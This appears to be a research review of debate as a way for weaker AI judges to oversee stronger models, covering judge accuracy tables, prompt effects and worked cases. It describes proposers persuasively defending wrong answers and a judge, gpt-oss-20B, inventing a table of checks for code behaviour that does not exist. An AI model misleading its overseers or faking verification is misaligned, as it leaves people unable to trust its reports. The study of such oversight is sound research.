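*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tests a looser kind of debate. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, writes an answer and defends it. Another copy, the critic, decides whether to agree with it. A weaker judge then labels the answer correct or incorrect. In this study's version of consultancy, the proposer defends an answer it chose itself. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes the same experiments, so the two accounts count as one piece of evidence.

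The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. The table shows the judges' accuracy, calculated from the reported error rates. The last column shows how often judges did their own checking when their verdict was correct. Its first figure is for judging the answer alone, and its second is for judging a debate.

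| Judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate | Own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 75.8% | 80.8% | 91.7% | 78% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% | 98% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 78.3% | 80.5% | 87.9% | 94% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 83.3% | 81.9% | 83.1% | 67% → 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | Programs | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.6% | 61% → 53% |

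Debate clearly helped three of the five judges. Each of those three was paired with a critic that was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and each checked what its critic said. The other two judges had critics that were no better than they were, and they did less checking once a critic was present. Five pairings are too few to show whether the critic's ability or the judge's checking matters more. The figures for checking are also uncertain, because a language model labelled samples of the transcripts and no person has verified its labels.

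The researchers did not vary any judge's reasoning budget. They kept each model's settings the same with and without debate, so the accuracy figures measure the value of the critic, not of longer reasoning.

One programming problem shows how a judge can use a critic well. The task was to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below n, the number of points in the tree, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Judging alone, Qwen3.5-35B retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out again and tested a tree with three points and a total of 3. The judge rejected the program because it failed to refuse this total, even though the minimum for three points is 5.

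In another case, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, ignored the critic's valid objection that the program failed when the input was 0. It wrote a table of checks in which the program handled 0 as a special case, although the code contained no such case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Asking the judge for more text might only have produced a longer table, since it had already written something that looked like verification.

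Carro and colleagues also found that debate had mixed effects on model judges when Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% before the debate to 90.4% after it (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop may be due to chance (p = 0.068). These comparisons varied the judge but not its reasoning budget. Both judges were right about 85% of the time before the debate, so there were more correct verdicts to overturn than wrong ones to fix.

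### Trusting the debaters or one's own reasoning

A judge that works things out for itself is harder to mislead, but it may reject a correct argument that it can't follow. Claude Opus 4.5's verdicts on the grid puzzles show both effects. The percentages below come from the error counts in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which cover 47 wrong answers and 72 right ones.

| What the judge saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
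|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 40% | 35% |
| The answer and the proposer's defence | 70% | 4% |
| The answer, the defence and a critic | 47% | 1% |

When the judge saw only the answer, it had to infer the puzzle's rule itself, and it could reject a correct grid if it inferred the wrong rule. The proposer's defence nearly eliminated these mistakes because it explained the rule. But defences of wrong answers were persuasive too, so the judge accepted far more wrong answers. Adding the critic reversed most of that increase without bringing back the mistaken rejections, though the judge still accepted slightly more wrong answers than when it saw only the answer.

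This is the study's closest test of persuasive but wrong arguments. The proposers defended answers they had chosen themselves, and nobody had trained them to deceive, so a debater trained to win might mislead the judge more often. Kenton and colleagues found a similar benefit from opposition. When a model argued for a wrong answer it had chosen itself, judges were much more likely to notice the error if a second model argued against it than if they heard only the first.

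Sometimes a judge rejects a correct answer that both debaters support. In one debate, the proposer and critic agreed that a program was correct, and it passed all ten tests. Qwen3.5-35B rejected it on the mistaken grounds that the program would overwrite the last item in a list when an index was −1. The line just above the supposed error ruled out that case. The judge then traced the program twice and got two different results, both wrong.

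This judge was instructed to check programs independently by tracing the program on an example, treating the proposer's defence as biased, and finding a specific failing input before rejecting a program. The researchers wondered whether these instructions encouraged judges to invent errors, so they removed them and ran the judges again. They measured performance by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect answers.

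| Judge | Prompt | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Demands checking | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Demands checking | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Demands checking | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Simpler | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The instruction to check hurt Qwen3.5-35B when there was no critic, made little difference to the larger Qwen model, and seems to have helped gpt-oss-20B. Part of the gpt-oss-20B result comes from formatting, because that model returned unreadable verdicts more often without the longer instructions.

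Elasky and colleagues say that the sceptical prompt made the judge reject many more correct answers without accepting many fewer wrong ones. Their error counts for Qwen3.5-35B don't fit this explanation well. When the judge had the sceptical prompt and saw only the answer, it rejected a correct program in only 4.7% of its verdicts and accepted a wrong one in 17%. Removing all the wrongful rejections would have raised macro-F1 to only about 0.71, so the judge must also have accepted fewer wrong programs under the simpler prompt. One possible reason is that the sceptical prompt also told the judge to lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

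Whether a judge should trust its own reasoning depends on how accurate that reasoning is compared with the critic's. Suppose a judge working alone is right about 70% of answers, a critic is right about 85%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 36% of answers, and the critic is right in 71% of those disagreements, so always following the critic would raise the judge's accuracy from 70% to 85%. If longer reasoning raises the judge's own accuracy to 90%, the critic is right in only 39% of their disagreements, and always following the critic would lower the judge's accuracy to 85%.

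The Qwen results fit this pattern. With the original prompt, replacing Qwen3.5-35B with the larger judge cut debate's advantage over consultancy from 0.14 to 0.03, almost entirely because the larger judge did better without a critic. More reasoning could likewise make a judge more accurate overall and debate less useful to it.

In practice, a judge rarely knows these percentages, and a critic trained to win may be much less reliable than one that reports what it finds. Checking the disputed claim is safer than deciding whom to trust. In the tree problem, the judge only had to confirm that three points can't give a total of 3, which it could do without being better than the critic at programming.

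A model judge can reason its way to the right answer and then drop it when other judges disagree, which makes the reasoning of little use. Carro and colleagues had panels of model judges discuss their verdicts. When the panel members were similar, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it, even though the judges that started out right were more confident. The pattern reversed when the panels were diverse.

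### When only the debaters have the source text

A judge with enough ability can check a program or a logic puzzle alone, but not a claim about a story it has never seen. Kenton and colleagues tested both situations. When only the debaters had the article, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with debate than without it. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, did worse.

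Stronger debaters also led to more accurate verdicts when only the debaters had the article, but made little difference on questions the judge could examine directly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on debaters for information the judges can't get themselves.

Reasoning can still help such a judge interpret what the debaters quote. In one debate, the debaters disagreed about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both quoted the article's statement that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. One argued that this made them the same structure, and the other that it made them different. A judge can work out from that statement alone that a duct formed by joining two others is not the same as either of them.

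A judge can also draw conclusions from what a debater fails to provide. In a consultancy about the game of Go, the consultant claimed that a program had first beaten a professional in 1996. Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, asked for the program, the player and a source. The consultant named a program but no player or source, so the judge concluded that the claim was unfounded and correctly chose 2016. This inference is useful, but it can mislead a judge when an honest debater lacks a source or a dishonest one invents one.

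A judge cannot recover a passage that neither debater quotes by reasoning for longer. If the honest debater misses the decisive sentence, more reasoning may only make the judge more confident in a guess. The arguments around the quotations may not help much either. Kenton and colleagues point out that in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, quotations alone seemed to help judges more than quotations with arguments.

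We might therefore expect a larger reasoning budget to help most when the judge can check the disputed claim itself, and less when the debaters control the evidence. To test this, researchers could give one judge the same finished debates under several budgets, with and without the source text. They would need a judge whose budget they can set, which rules out Claude Opus 4.7, for example. It adjusts its own amount of reasoning and doesn't accept a manual budget, according to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*.

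### Rating speeches on contested topics

Many real debates have no answer key, so researchers can only compare a model's verdicts with people's. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) did this with 631 opening speeches, averaging about 600 words, on 76 topics such as whether to exploit genetic engineering further. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how well it worked as an opening speech in support of its topic. The researchers then had 23 language models rate the same speeches.

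Larger models ranked the speeches much as people did, but gave lower scores. Qwen-72B gave speeches by expert human debaters an average of about 4, close to the human ratings. It gave an average of about 1.5 to speeches written by GPT-2, a much older model, which was almost two points below the human ratings. Sternlicht and colleagues say GPT-2's speeches may flow well but have weak arguments. The human raters may therefore have given more credit for fluency than the model did, but the speeches differed in too many ways to be sure.

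Sternlicht and colleagues found that asking models to justify a score before giving it slightly increased agreement with people for most of the larger models but reduced it for some smaller ones. Some of the decline may come from answers that the researchers' software couldn't read. The study also included four models trained to reason, and one of them, o3, agreed with people less than its general ability would suggest. The study did not vary the reasoning budget.

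Agreeing with human raters is also different from resisting style, because a model that ignored confident delivery would agree less with raters who liked it. The five best-performing judges all rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those by expert human debaters, but nobody collected human ratings of the GPT-4.1 speeches. In their explanations, the judges most often praised those speeches as coherent and clear, which could describe better arguments or just smoother prose.
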